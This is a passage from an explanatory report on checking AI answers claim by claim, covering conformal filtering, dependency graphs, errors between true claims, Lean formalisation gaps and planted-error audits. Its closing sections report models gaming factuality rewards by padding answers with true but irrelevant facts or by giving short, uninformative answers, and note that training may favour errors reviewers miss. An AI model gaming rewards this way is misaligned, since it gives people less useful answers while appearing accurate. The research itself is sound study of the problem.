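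Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the same principle to decide how many checks a claim needs. In their procedure, an AI model defends a claim and a person checks parts of its argument one at a time. The person rejects the claim after the first failed check and accepts it after enough successful ones. More checks catch more false claims, but each check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

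Suppose a false claim passes each check at most 50% of the time and a true one passes at least 98% of the time, whatever happened in the earlier checks. If a claim must pass all five checks to be accepted, at most about 3% of false claims and at least about 90% of true ones will be. With ten checks, the figures are about 0.1% and 82%. These limits hold even if the checks aren't independent, but the person running the review has to know the two pass rates. For some tasks, the rates can be worked out from the task itself. If a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random has at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding a problem. There is no such simple calculation for a claim about gas emissions.

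Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 that directly tested combining human verdicts in this way. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Requiring every claim to be true also rejects an answer for a trivial mistake. Factuality scores avoid this by reporting the share of claims that are true, but the hydrogen answer would then get four out of five, or 80%, although its main conclusion is wrong. A better rule would take into account how much depends on each claim:

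| If this claim is false | The 20% cut | The fall to 80,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| The pipes tolerate the blend | Loses its support, because the town cannot use the blend safely | Loses its support |
| The rules permit the blend | Loses its support, because the town cannot use the blend legally | Loses its support |
| Burning hydrogen emits no CO2 | Loses its support | Loses its support |
| Heating emits 100,000 tonnes a year | Not affected | Loses its support |

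### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph records these relationships with arrows from each claim to those that rest on it. Mathematicians already use such graphs to divide up the work of checking long proofs. For example, users of Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, plan large projects with a tool called leanblueprint. It shows every definition, intermediate result and theorem as a separate item, with arrows showing which items each one depends on and a label showing whether Lean has checked it.

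Splitting a proof into steps lets people work on one step without understanding the whole proof. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, gives the example of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, whose proof Terence Tao and his collaborators translated into Lean. Many people contributed, including non-experts who took on individual steps. Their work was easy to combine because Lean checked every piece by the same rules.

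Ma proposes similar graphs, called blueprints, for research in general. Authors would publish a blueprint alongside each paper, so that reviewers would not have to reconstruct the argument from the text. A blueprint has separate items for claims, evidence, assumptions, definitions and open questions. Links show, for example, that one item supports or contradicts another. Each item also has a status. A claim can be draft, stated or supported, and evidence can be missing, cited or verified. A reviewer can examine one claim and its support, and attach a "risk" to it that the author must answer.

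The graph also has to distinguish premises that a conclusion needs together from separate reasons that would each be enough. Suppose a conclusion has three independent premises, each 90% likely to be true. If it needs all three, the chance that it is supported is 73%. If any one would be enough, the chance is 99.9%. A blueprint shows joint support with a "synthesis" item that explains how the premises combine, which is close to what a linking claim does. Ma uses one to argue that peer review now filters out less bad work because papers used to take a lot of effort to produce, now take little, and still take a lot to check. None of these points would establish the conclusion alone.

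Software can find some faults in a blueprint, such as circular support or a claim marked "supported" with nothing supporting it. But research in general has no equivalent of Lean, so "supported" means only that the author considers the claim settled. An author can also hide the hardest part of an argument inside one large item, and an AI model can generate a convincing blueprint for a bad argument. Ma built a working prototype but has not yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers time or help them find more errors.

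For AI answers, a graph could also help decide which claims to review first. If the engineer finds that the pipes cannot take the blend, for instance, there is no need to pay a lawyer to study the rules. Yi, Minot and Lee (2026), in *GRACE*, send a claim to an expert when:

priority × (1 − confidence in the automatic verdict) > cost of the review

A claim has higher priority if verifying it could settle a cluster of related claims, or if it is far from anything already established. A claim with a priority of 0.8, a confidence of 0.6 and a cost of 0.2 goes to an expert, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, which is more than 0.2.

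GRACE uses a graph that links each claim to the AI answers and trusted documents that contain it, rather than to the claims it rests on. Yi and colleagues added the trusted documents because a graph of AI answers alone makes a false claim look well supported if the model keeps repeating it. In most of their tests of expert review, a language model stood in for the expert.

### Removing doubtful claims with conformal factuality

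So far, the combined verdict has been a probability for the whole answer. Another approach is to remove doubtful claims until the rest are likely enough to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a cutoff with a known error rate. Their procedure has four steps:

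1. Collect answers to n practice questions, split them into claims, and have people label each claim as true or not.
2. Give each claim a confidence score. The version that worked best asks the model the same question five more times and counts how often the claim reappears.
3. For each practice answer, find the lowest cutoff at which every claim that remains is true.
4. Sort these cutoffs from lowest to highest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. Remove all claims below it from new answers.

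With 99 practice answers and an error rate of 10%, the system uses the 90th cutoff. If a new question comes from the same source as the practice questions, the cutoff that its answer needs is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. This gives the guarantee:

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee doesn't assume that claims are independent or that the confidence scores are accurate. With poor scores, the cutoff has to be higher, so the system removes more true claims.

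Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. Removing about half of the claims in biographies raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

People labelled each claim as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. The researchers counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as errors. Treating "cannot judge" as "false" is cautious, but in expert review it could remove many true claims just because the right specialist was unavailable.

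The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning the new question could just as well have been one of the practice questions. A cutoff based on biographies therefore gives no guarantee for questions about gas grids. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the practice ones or when the material included distractors.

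The guarantee is also only an average across all questions. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered answers were much less likely to be correct for some kinds of subject than for others. If one question in five is about a rare topic, a 90% guarantee could combine 98% for common topics with 58% for rare ones. A small practice set adds uncertainty. When Mohri and Hashimoto set the cutoff with 25 questions, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits.

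An answer can also pass because it contains almost no claims. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left empty or uninformative answers, which count as correct because they contain no false claims. So they also measured how often any claims remained and whether those claims were enough to answer the question. A filter that left the town with only "burning hydrogen emits no CO2" would meet its target without helping anyone decide.

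Some later methods remove fewer claims. *IntroConformal* (2026), designed for answers about images, limits the expected share of false claims among those that remain. A 5% limit allows one false claim in 20 on average. This may be acceptable in a description, but one false step can ruin a chain of reasoning. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards answers with high-scoring claims instead of deleting claims afterwards. Its answers were more useful, especially when the claims depended heavily on one another.

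### Coherent factuality

Judging claims one by one can leave gaps in an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from algebra, in which a solution calculates the slope of a line in two ways and sets the results equal. The older method, which judges each claim separately, removes one of the calculations but keeps the step that refers to it, so the reader can no longer follow the argument.

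Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which requires each claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted knowledge. A language model draws a dependency graph of the solution, and the filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. The system tries a series of cutoffs on practice solutions, checks which of the filtered versions are coherent and correct, and chooses a cutoff the same way as before. This guarantees that, on average, at least 1 − α of the filtered solutions will meet the stricter standard.

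On competition mathematics problems, the method met a 90% target while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The older method missed its targets under the stricter standard. The new method's filtered solutions also helped the model more when it was asked to complete them. With a 95% target, the model's error rate fell from 28% to 10%, compared with 26% for solutions filtered by the older method.

The experiment also tested conditional verdicts, a cheaper form of labelling in which annotators judged whether each claim would be true if everything it rested on were true. Other labels came from judging whole sets of claims together. Cutoffs based on the conditional verdicts met their targets when the researchers checked them against these labels. This is good evidence that separate verdicts and a graph can sometimes replace a judgment of the whole argument. On a second dataset, of reasoning problems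 stated in words, the results missed their targets somewhat, possibly because some graphs were wrong.

In mathematics, however, one annotator can follow every step, and the steps have a clear order. The language model that drew the graphs, GPT-4o, struggled with long solutions, and its graphs of biographies made no sense because the facts did not build on one another. People may also disagree about whether a step follows, since a mathematician may accept a jump that a student would not. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach to science by checking each step as the model writes it and trying another path when a step fails. The method's accuracy on a set of physics problems was 50.1%, only slightly above the 49.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

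Coherence doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free filtered solutions contained the correct final answer. In many of the others, the filter presumably removed the conclusion along with the doubtful steps.

With correct verdicts, a coherent filter would remove the 20% cut and the 80,000 tonnes from the hydrogen answer, leaving four true claims without a conclusion. But these filters score a claim by how often the model repeats it, and a model that confuses volume with energy once will probably do so again. The 20% claim could therefore score high and stay in, even though the guarantee holds on average. The practice answers also need correct labels, so for answers that span several fields, somebody has to judge whether each conclusion follows from claims in fields they may not know.

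## How an answer can be wrong when every claim in it is right

The specialists who reviewed the hydrogen answer made no mistakes. The pipes tolerate the blend, the rules permit it, burning hydrogen emits no CO2, and the town's heating emits 100,000 tonnes a year. The answer is still wrong, because its conclusion uses "20%" in a different sense from the claims.

The engineer approved a blend that is 20% hydrogen by volume. A cubic metre of hydrogen carries about 30% of the energy in a cubic metre of methane, the main component of natural gas. Hydrogen's share of the heat is therefore:

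(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 7%

If the town needs as much heat as before, natural gas still has to supply the other 93%, so emissions fall to about 93,000 tonnes, not 80,000. (This treats natural gas as pure methane and assumes that boilers burn both gases equally well.)

A cubic metre of the blend emits 20% less CO2 than a cubic metre of natural gas, which makes the 20% cut easy to believe. But it also gives 14% less heat, so the town has to burn about 16% more gas to stay equally warm. Cutting emissions by 20% would take a blend with about 45% hydrogen by volume, and nobody has asked the engineer whether the pipes tolerate that.

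### Why no specialist checked the step from volume to heat

Each reviewer answered a different question, and "20%" meant something different in each:

| Reviewer | Question | What "20%" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline engineer | Do the pipes tolerate the blend? | Volume of gas |
| Lawyer | Do the rules permit the blend? | Volume of gas |
| Chemist | Does burning hydrogen emit CO2? | Nothing, as the claim has no percentage |
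| Statistician | Does heating emit 100,000 tonnes a year? | Nothing, as the claim has no percentage |
| Reviewer of the conclusion | Is 20% off 100,000 equal to 80,000? | Tonnes of CO2 |

The conclusion follows only if hydrogen that makes up 20% of the gas also supplies 20% of the heat, and the answer doesn't include that premise. A splitter extracts only what is stated in an answer, so no reviewer saw the premise. More expertise on the first four claims would not have helped. The engineer who approved the claim about the pipes probably knew how much energy hydrogen carries, but the system didn't send them a claim about it.

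A system could expose the gap by writing out the steps between the claims and the conclusion as linking claims:

| Linking claim | Who can judge it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen that makes up 20% of the gas by volume supplies 20% of the heat. | Gas engineer | False, as it supplies about 7% |
| The town will need as much heat as before. | Energy planner | True, unless the town has other plans, such as insulating homes |
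| Emissions fall by the same percentage as the heat from natural gas. | Emissions accountant | True if the town counts only CO2 from burning |

The gas engineer could reject the first of these within a minute. The hard part is realising that somebody needs to write it down.

### Mismatched units

NASA lost a spacecraft to a mistake of this kind in September 1999. The Mars Climate Orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to control its spin, and each firing slightly changed its path. Software on the ground calculated the effect of each firing, and navigators used the results to predict the spacecraft's path. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board found in its *Phase I Report* (1999) that the software gave the results in pound-seconds, but the navigators' models treated them as newton-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the models underestimated the effect of every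 firing by that factor. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The orbiter was supposed to pass about 226 km above Mars on arrival, but it passed at about 57 km, well below the minimum of about 80 km that it could survive.

Unlike the hydrogen answer, the data file violated a written specification, which required metric units. Anyone who compared the two could have found the error. But the navigators had joined the project shortly before launch and had not helped test the ground software. They noticed that some of the data conflicted, but according to the board, the team tried to resolve such conflicts by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

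A claim-review system could easily repeat that failure. A reviewer may notice something elsewhere in the answer that looks wrong, but have nowhere to report it if the form accepts only a verdict on their own claim. Reviewers need a way to flag these problems, and someone has to be responsible for following them up.

The board also recommended auditing all the data that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Lockheed Martin exchanged for the next spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander. The equivalent for an AI answer is to check every number that one claim takes from another. Software can do much of this when the numbers have units. Percentages are harder because they have none, so the splitter should always write what a percentage is a share of. "20% of the gas by volume" and "20% of the CO2" are then clearly different quantities, and a program could reject any attempt to treat one as the other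 without a claim that links them.

### Mismatched definitions in computer-checked proofs

Definitions can be mismatched, just as units can. The clearest examples come from mathematics, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof, leaving people to check only what the proof is about.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its "natural numbers", which include zero. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as meaningful.

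People would soon notice this slip, because they couldn't prove the false statement. A definition that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof works and nothing looks wrong.

Sometimes the formal proof is of a different result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. Someone who knew only that Lean had checked the code could easily think it had checked the conjecture.

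Comparing a formal statement with the intended one can take a lot of expert time. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The formal statement alone relied on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The post's author had not yet met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases.

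Physicists had to make this comparison in November 2026, when a committee of five experts reviewed OpenAI's Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements were standard, and whether the formal version matched the informal one.

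In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem was initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. So the announced result was right, but verifying the original theorem in Lean had not been enough to show it. The link between the theorem and the announcement was a claim about physics, and it took people who knew the physics to notice that it needed more support.

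A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI model may change the argument while producing code that Lean will accept. The formal proof can still establish the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written steps are correct.

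Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which no program can solve. This result covers all possible texts, but the Yang–Mills committee had only one to deal with, and it succeeded by asking what the theorem would have to include before a physicist would accept it. Before looking at the claims in other answers, reviewers could likewise list what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold, then compare that list with what the claims establish.

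### False order and false cause

A true story can mislead if it puts events in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a man who hits his girlfriend. They break up, and she later goes to the cinema with someone else. A summary that starts with the cinema trip suggests that it provoked the violence, although each sentence is true.

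MontageLie is a test built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model, GPT-4o mini, first split each summary into events in chronological order. Software then shuffled the events so that a set share of pairs were in the wrong order, 80–90% for the lies meant to be easiest to detect and 5–15% for the hardest. Finally, the model wrote a new summary from the shuffled events, one at a time, with an instruction to present each event as happening after the ones before it. People checked 200 of these false summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

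The evaluators had to tell the false summaries from the true ones by comparing them with the source. The scores in the table are AUC-ROC, the probability that an evaluator rates a true summary above a false one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Evaluator | What it judges | Average score | Score on the hardest lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Whole summary | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole summary | 63.5% | 59.2% |
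| AlignScore | Separate sentences | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| FActScore, with GPT-4o mini | Separate claims | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o mini | Separate claims and the order of events | 65.3% | 57.9% |

None of the existing evaluators averaged more than 65%. The models are old, and current ones would probably do better on whole summaries. The more lasting result is that the same model scored nearly 14 points lower, no better than guessing, when it judged claims separately (first and fourth rows). A stronger model could not fix this, because splitting the false summary and the true one produces almost the same list of claims.

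DoveScore is the researchers' own remedy. It separates events from descriptions, such as a person's appearance, and checks each one against the source. It then puts the true events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the summary, and compares the two lists. The order score is 1 minus the share of pairs that are in a different order. The full formula is:

score = E × (share of events that are true) × (order score) + D × (share of descriptions that are true)

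Here E is the share of the facts that are events, and D is the share that are descriptions. Suppose the misleading cinema story also says, correctly, that the woman is beautiful. Three of the four facts are events, so E is 0.75 and D is 0.25. Two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so the order score is 1/3. The story's total is 0.75 × 1 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, whereas a method that only checked the facts would give it 1.

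DoveScore beat the best older text-splitting method by more than 8 percentage points. But it beat GPT-4o mini's judgment of the whole summary by only one point, and did slightly worse than that judgment on the hardest lies. So checking the order of events recovered roughly what splitting had lost. DoveScore's advantage over a whole-text judgment is that it shows which events are out of place.

Getting events in the right order also doesn't establish that one caused another. A patient may take a drug and then recover even if the drug did nothing. A splitter should therefore turn "because", "led to" and similar words into linking claims, and send them to someone who can judge causes in that field. A splitter that works one sentence at a time is likely to miss these relations, as Liu and colleagues found with SAFE. Some causes are implied only by putting two sentences next to each other.

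### True facts about different people or places

An answer can also combine true facts about two people with the same name as if they were one person. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found that language models did this when writing biographies from retrieved documents. FActScore overestimated how accurate these biographies were because each separate fact was true of somebody with that name.

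D-FActScore, a revised version of FActScore, checks which facts a text presents as being about the same person and gives credit only if they are true of one person. Four widely used open-weight models scored over 10% lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore. Those models are from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may have changed, but FActScore would still miss the error if a newer model combined facts about different people.

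The problem also occurs outside biographies. The figure of 100,000 tonnes might be true of a county with the same name as the town, while the claim about pipes is true of the town's own grid. A statistician and an engineer could each approve their claim without knowing that the other had looked up a different place.

Adding details to each claim helps, as with the Swedish footballer in *Molecular Facts*, but too many details can mislead a verifier model. To avoid this, the splitter could keep identities outside the claims by giving each person, place and dataset in the answer a code. Reviewers could record exactly what they looked up for each code, and a program would check that they all looked up the same thing. This would also catch two reviewers who used figures from different years.

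### Assumptions that cannot all hold

Reviewers often have to assume something that the claim leaves out. Suppose the pipeline engineer approves the blend assuming that gas flow will stay the same, while the emissions accountant assumes that homes will get the same amount of heat. Both assumptions are reasonable, but with a blend of 20% hydrogen they can't both be true. Homes would get 14% less heat at the same flow, and to keep the heat the same, the pipes would have to carry 16% more gas, which the engineer has not approved.

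The obvious remedy is to have each reviewer list their assumptions, then have a person or a language model look for conflicts. If five reviewers list four assumptions each, there are 20 assumptions and 190 pairs to compare, which is easy for software. But comparing pairs would miss this conflict, because it involves three conditions:

- The blend is 20% hydrogen by volume.
- The flow of gas stays the same.
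- Homes get the same amount of heat.

Any two of these assumptions are compatible. For instance, with no hydrogen, the flow and the heat can both stay the same. The problem appears only when someone considers all three together, and 20 assumptions form 1,140 groups of three. Putting the numbers into one simple model of the gas grid would be more practical than checking every group, because a contradiction would show up as a sum that doesn't work. For assumptions without numbers, somebody has to read the whole list.

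There is little direct evidence on this kind of error. In one real case, David Saltz found a contradiction in the 2007 passage on Himalayan glaciers by comparing two consecutive sentences. That was an easy case because both statements were on the page. Reviewers' unstated assumptions don't appear on the page unless the system prompts reviewers to state them.

### What an answer leaves out

When an answer omits something, there is no claim about it to send to a reviewer. The hydrogen answer counts only the CO2 from burning gas in the town and leaves out the CO2 from making the hydrogen. Making a tonne of hydrogen from natural gas, without capturing the CO2, emits about nine tonnes of CO2, while the natural gas it replaces would have emitted only about 6.7 tonnes when burned. The town's own emissions would still fall to 93,000 tonnes, but the total including production would rise to about 102,000.

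The chemist correctly confirmed that burning hydrogen emits no CO2, but none of the five original claims covers hydrogen production. Whether this omission makes the answer wrong depends on the question. It matters a great deal if a council wants to slow climate change, but it may not matter if an official is reporting the town's direct emissions.

Software can look for omissions by comparing an answer with other sources. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods. One splits the texts into small statements and looks for those that the answer doesn't support. Another turns the sources into questions and answers and checks how the responses differ. The simplest gives a language model the texts and asks it directly what is missing.

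The simple method was surprisingly effective compared with the other two, although it was less robust, and its results were less detailed and harder to interpret. This resembles the MontageLie result, where a model that read the whole text did better than methods that checked its parts. In expert review, the simple method could list possible omissions, and specialists could decide which ones matter.

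The comparison works only if the sources contain the missing point. If every document about the town's plan leaves out how the hydrogen is made, the answer will look complete. Specialists can fill some of these gaps if the system asks them for a verdict and also asks what someone in their field would want to know before relying on the conclusion. The chemist might then mention production, even though checking the claim about burning did not require it.

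An answer can also fail to credit earlier work. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's Yang–Mills material did not properly credit the work behind the construction. Lean could not have detected this, because missing credit doesn't make a proof invalid.

### Whether people can judge one link at a time

Writing out the links between claims as claims themselves lets the system handle a faulty link like any other wrong claim. This works only if people can judge a link without seeing everything around it.

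Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments in which combining people's verdicts on single steps proved unreliable. Ought ran these experiments and reported them in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The arguments were about film reviews, and judges evaluated each step without seeing the review or the other steps, so nobody saw the whole task. Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

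Rubin-Toles and colleagues had better results with conditional verdicts in mathematics, probably because mathematicians mostly agree on when one step follows from another, while people can reasonably disagree about what a sentence in a film review implies. The link between volume and heat is closer to mathematics because a gas engineer can calculate the answer. A link such as "the rules allow it, so the council will face no legal trouble" is closer to the film reviews.

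It also matters who writes the linking claims. The model that wrote the answer can state its reasoning, but if it treated a share of volume as a share of energy, it may leave out the step that converts one to the other. A different model or a person could try to derive the conclusion from the other claims alone. In the hydrogen answer, those claims give 100,000 tonnes, a fifth of the gas by volume and no CO2 from hydrogen. Anyone trying this would get stuck without the energy content of each gas, which is the missing linking claim. This approach seems promising for calculations, but none of the experiments described here measured how many missing links it finds.

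### Giving someone the whole answer

Specialists in fields such as medicine, statistics and toxicology assess each new drug application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and each discipline traditionally wrote a separate review. In a 2019 notice, *New Drugs Regulatory Program Modernization*, the FDA announced a single integrated review with an executive summary, an assessment that the disciplines write together, and appendices. The disciplines organise their work around the main issues that the drug raises, such as whether a side effect outweighs the benefit, which one field often cannot settle alone.

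*Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration* (Herder, Morten and Doshi, 2020) criticised the change, raising legal concerns and warning that the public would lose knowledge that the separate reviews had preserved. Separate reviews are valuable partly because outsiders can see what the statistician thought before the team agreed on a position. A joint document can make a serious disagreement look like a minor reservation. Since 2007, US law has required the FDA to publish a summary that notes disagreements within the review team, but a summary can't replace the original analysis.

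A claim-review system can record each specialist's verdict first, then have the specialists write a joint assessment of the conclusion, and keep both. The FDA's change to joint reviews shows that a large organisation can run them, but it was not an experiment, so it doesn't show whether joint reviews find more errors.

Even people who see the whole work often miss such errors. In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers at a journal of emergency medicine a complete but made-up paper in their field, with deliberate errors. About 200 returned a review, and 68% of them did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions.

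A reviewer of the whole answer therefore needs a narrower job than deciding whether it seems right. They could check only the links between claims, tracing each number in the conclusion back to the claim it came from. This does not require expertise in every field. A careful generalist who doesn't know how much energy hydrogen carries could still ask why 20% of the gas should mean 20% of the emissions, and send that question to an engineer.

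### Overlapping assignments

A system can send some claims to more than one reviewer instead of appointing one person to read everything. If the pipeline engineer also receives the fifth hydrogen claim, an expert on gas will see both the blend and the conclusion. This adds only five minutes to the 55 that the three reviewers needed in the earlier example, because the engineer has already read the context.

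Having a reviewer judge both claims in every pair takes much more time. A report with 20 claims has 190 pairs, and four reviewers who each judge five different claims would cover only 40 of them. To cover all 190, each claim would have to appear in at least five groups of five, which requires at least 20 groups. If each group goes to a reviewer who spends 30 minutes reading the report and five minutes judging each claim, the total rises from 220 minutes to at least 1,100.

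A dependency graph can reduce the extra reviewing that overlapping assignments require, because only claims that support the same conclusion need to be assigned together. But the graph will omit any connection its author missed, so a few random overlaps would also help. There appears to be no direct test of whether overlapping assignments help reviewers find errors in how claims fit together. A simple trial could give two groups of reviewers the same total time, overlap the assignments in only one group, and compare how many known errors each group finds.

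### Planting errors to measure detection

A developer can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting some, as medical journals have done for decades. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers papers that each contained nine major planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about two thirds of them.

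To measure errors between claims, the developer has to change how the claims fit together while leaving each one true. For errors of order, software can shuffle the events in a correct account, as in MontageLie. A developer could also join facts about two people with the same name, remove an important condition, or treat a share of volume as a share of energy. Experts should check that each planted error leaves the claims true and makes the conclusion wrong.

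Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 60%. If they also find six real errors, there were probably about ten in total, of which they missed four:

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ detection rate = 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10

With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the number of missed errors is very uncertain. A developer would need many more planted errors, and should report the rate separately for each kind of error, because reviewers might find nearly all the mismatched units and almost none of the omissions.

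The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. People tend to plant the kinds of errors they already know about, and an AI model may make other kinds. The assumption is even less safe if training rewards the model for answers that reviewers approve, because the errors that remain may be the ones reviewers are worst at finding.

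## What happens when a model is trained on the verdicts

A developer can also use reviewers' verdicts to train the model that wrote the answers, usually by reinforcement learning. The verdicts determine each answer's reward, and whatever earns a high reward becomes more common, even if reviewers were wrong to approve it.

### From verdicts to rewards

Developers often train models on people's overall preferences between answers. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argued that one overall preference gives a model little to learn from when answers are long. People also struggle to compare answers that each have several kinds of fault. Feedback that marks where each fault occurs and what kind it is gives the model more information.

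There are two simple ways to turn verdicts on claims into a reward. One is the share of claims that are true. The other is all or nothing, with 1 for an answer that has no false claims and 0 for any other. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used a reward of each type as a baseline for its own method. The hydrogen answer, with four true claims and a false conclusion, would earn 0.8 by the share and 0 by the all-or-nothing rule. If the model dropped the conclusion, it would earn 1 under either rule, but the council would learn nothing about the effect on emissions.

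A reward can also depend on who gave the verdict. *FARCA* (2026) averages the scores of the separate facts in a model's reasoning, weighting each by how reliable the check is. A claim-review system could similarly give more weight to an engineer's verdict on the pipes than to a verifier model's.

Training needs far more verdicts than experts can provide. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 3,900 questions with four answers each. If each answer had about 40 claims, as the trained model's answers did in tests, the training run needed more than 600,000 verdicts. One expert giving 40 verdicts every day would need 43 years to produce them.

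Software therefore has to give most of the verdicts. One option is a reward model, which learns from a limited set of human verdicts to predict the rest. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids slow web searches during training by using a reward model for truthfulness and a checklist of facts. A reward model that learned from specialists would copy their mistakes and add its own. Training could then favour answers that score well because of either kind of mistake.

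### Gains and side effects

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a reward with three parts. F is the number of claims in the answer that web evidence supports, and T is the total number of claims:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

R is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first part is close to the share of supported claims, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep answers relevant. The developer chooses λ and μ to set how much the last two parts count.

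The table gives average results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| What the reward included | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share supported and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
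| Share supported and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The reward that had a bonus for detail but no relevance part produced the best factuality scores and the least popular answers. The model added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes, it said that few details about his work were available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Adding relevance to the reward kept most of the accuracy gain and produced answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original ones.

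Strict rewards can also make a model say less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a reward of 1 for an answer with no unsupported sentences and 0 for any other. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 16 to 12, and the answers covered less of what the questions asked for. When they instead rewarded only coverage of a checklist of key points, the model made 36 claims per answer, and fewer than 10% of its answers were fully supported. Rewarding a weighted sum of support, coverage and relevance improved all three over the original model, but raised the share of fully supported answers only to 27%.

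Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, had better results with an all-or-nothing reward. A verifier model compared the whole answer with retrieved documents and gave a reward of 1 if nothing in the answer contradicted them. After training, the number of claims in a biography by Qwen3-8B fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On a set of short factual questions, the model learned to say "I don't know" 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. The training needed a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. When the penalty was too weak, the model got the reward by giving short, uninformative answers.

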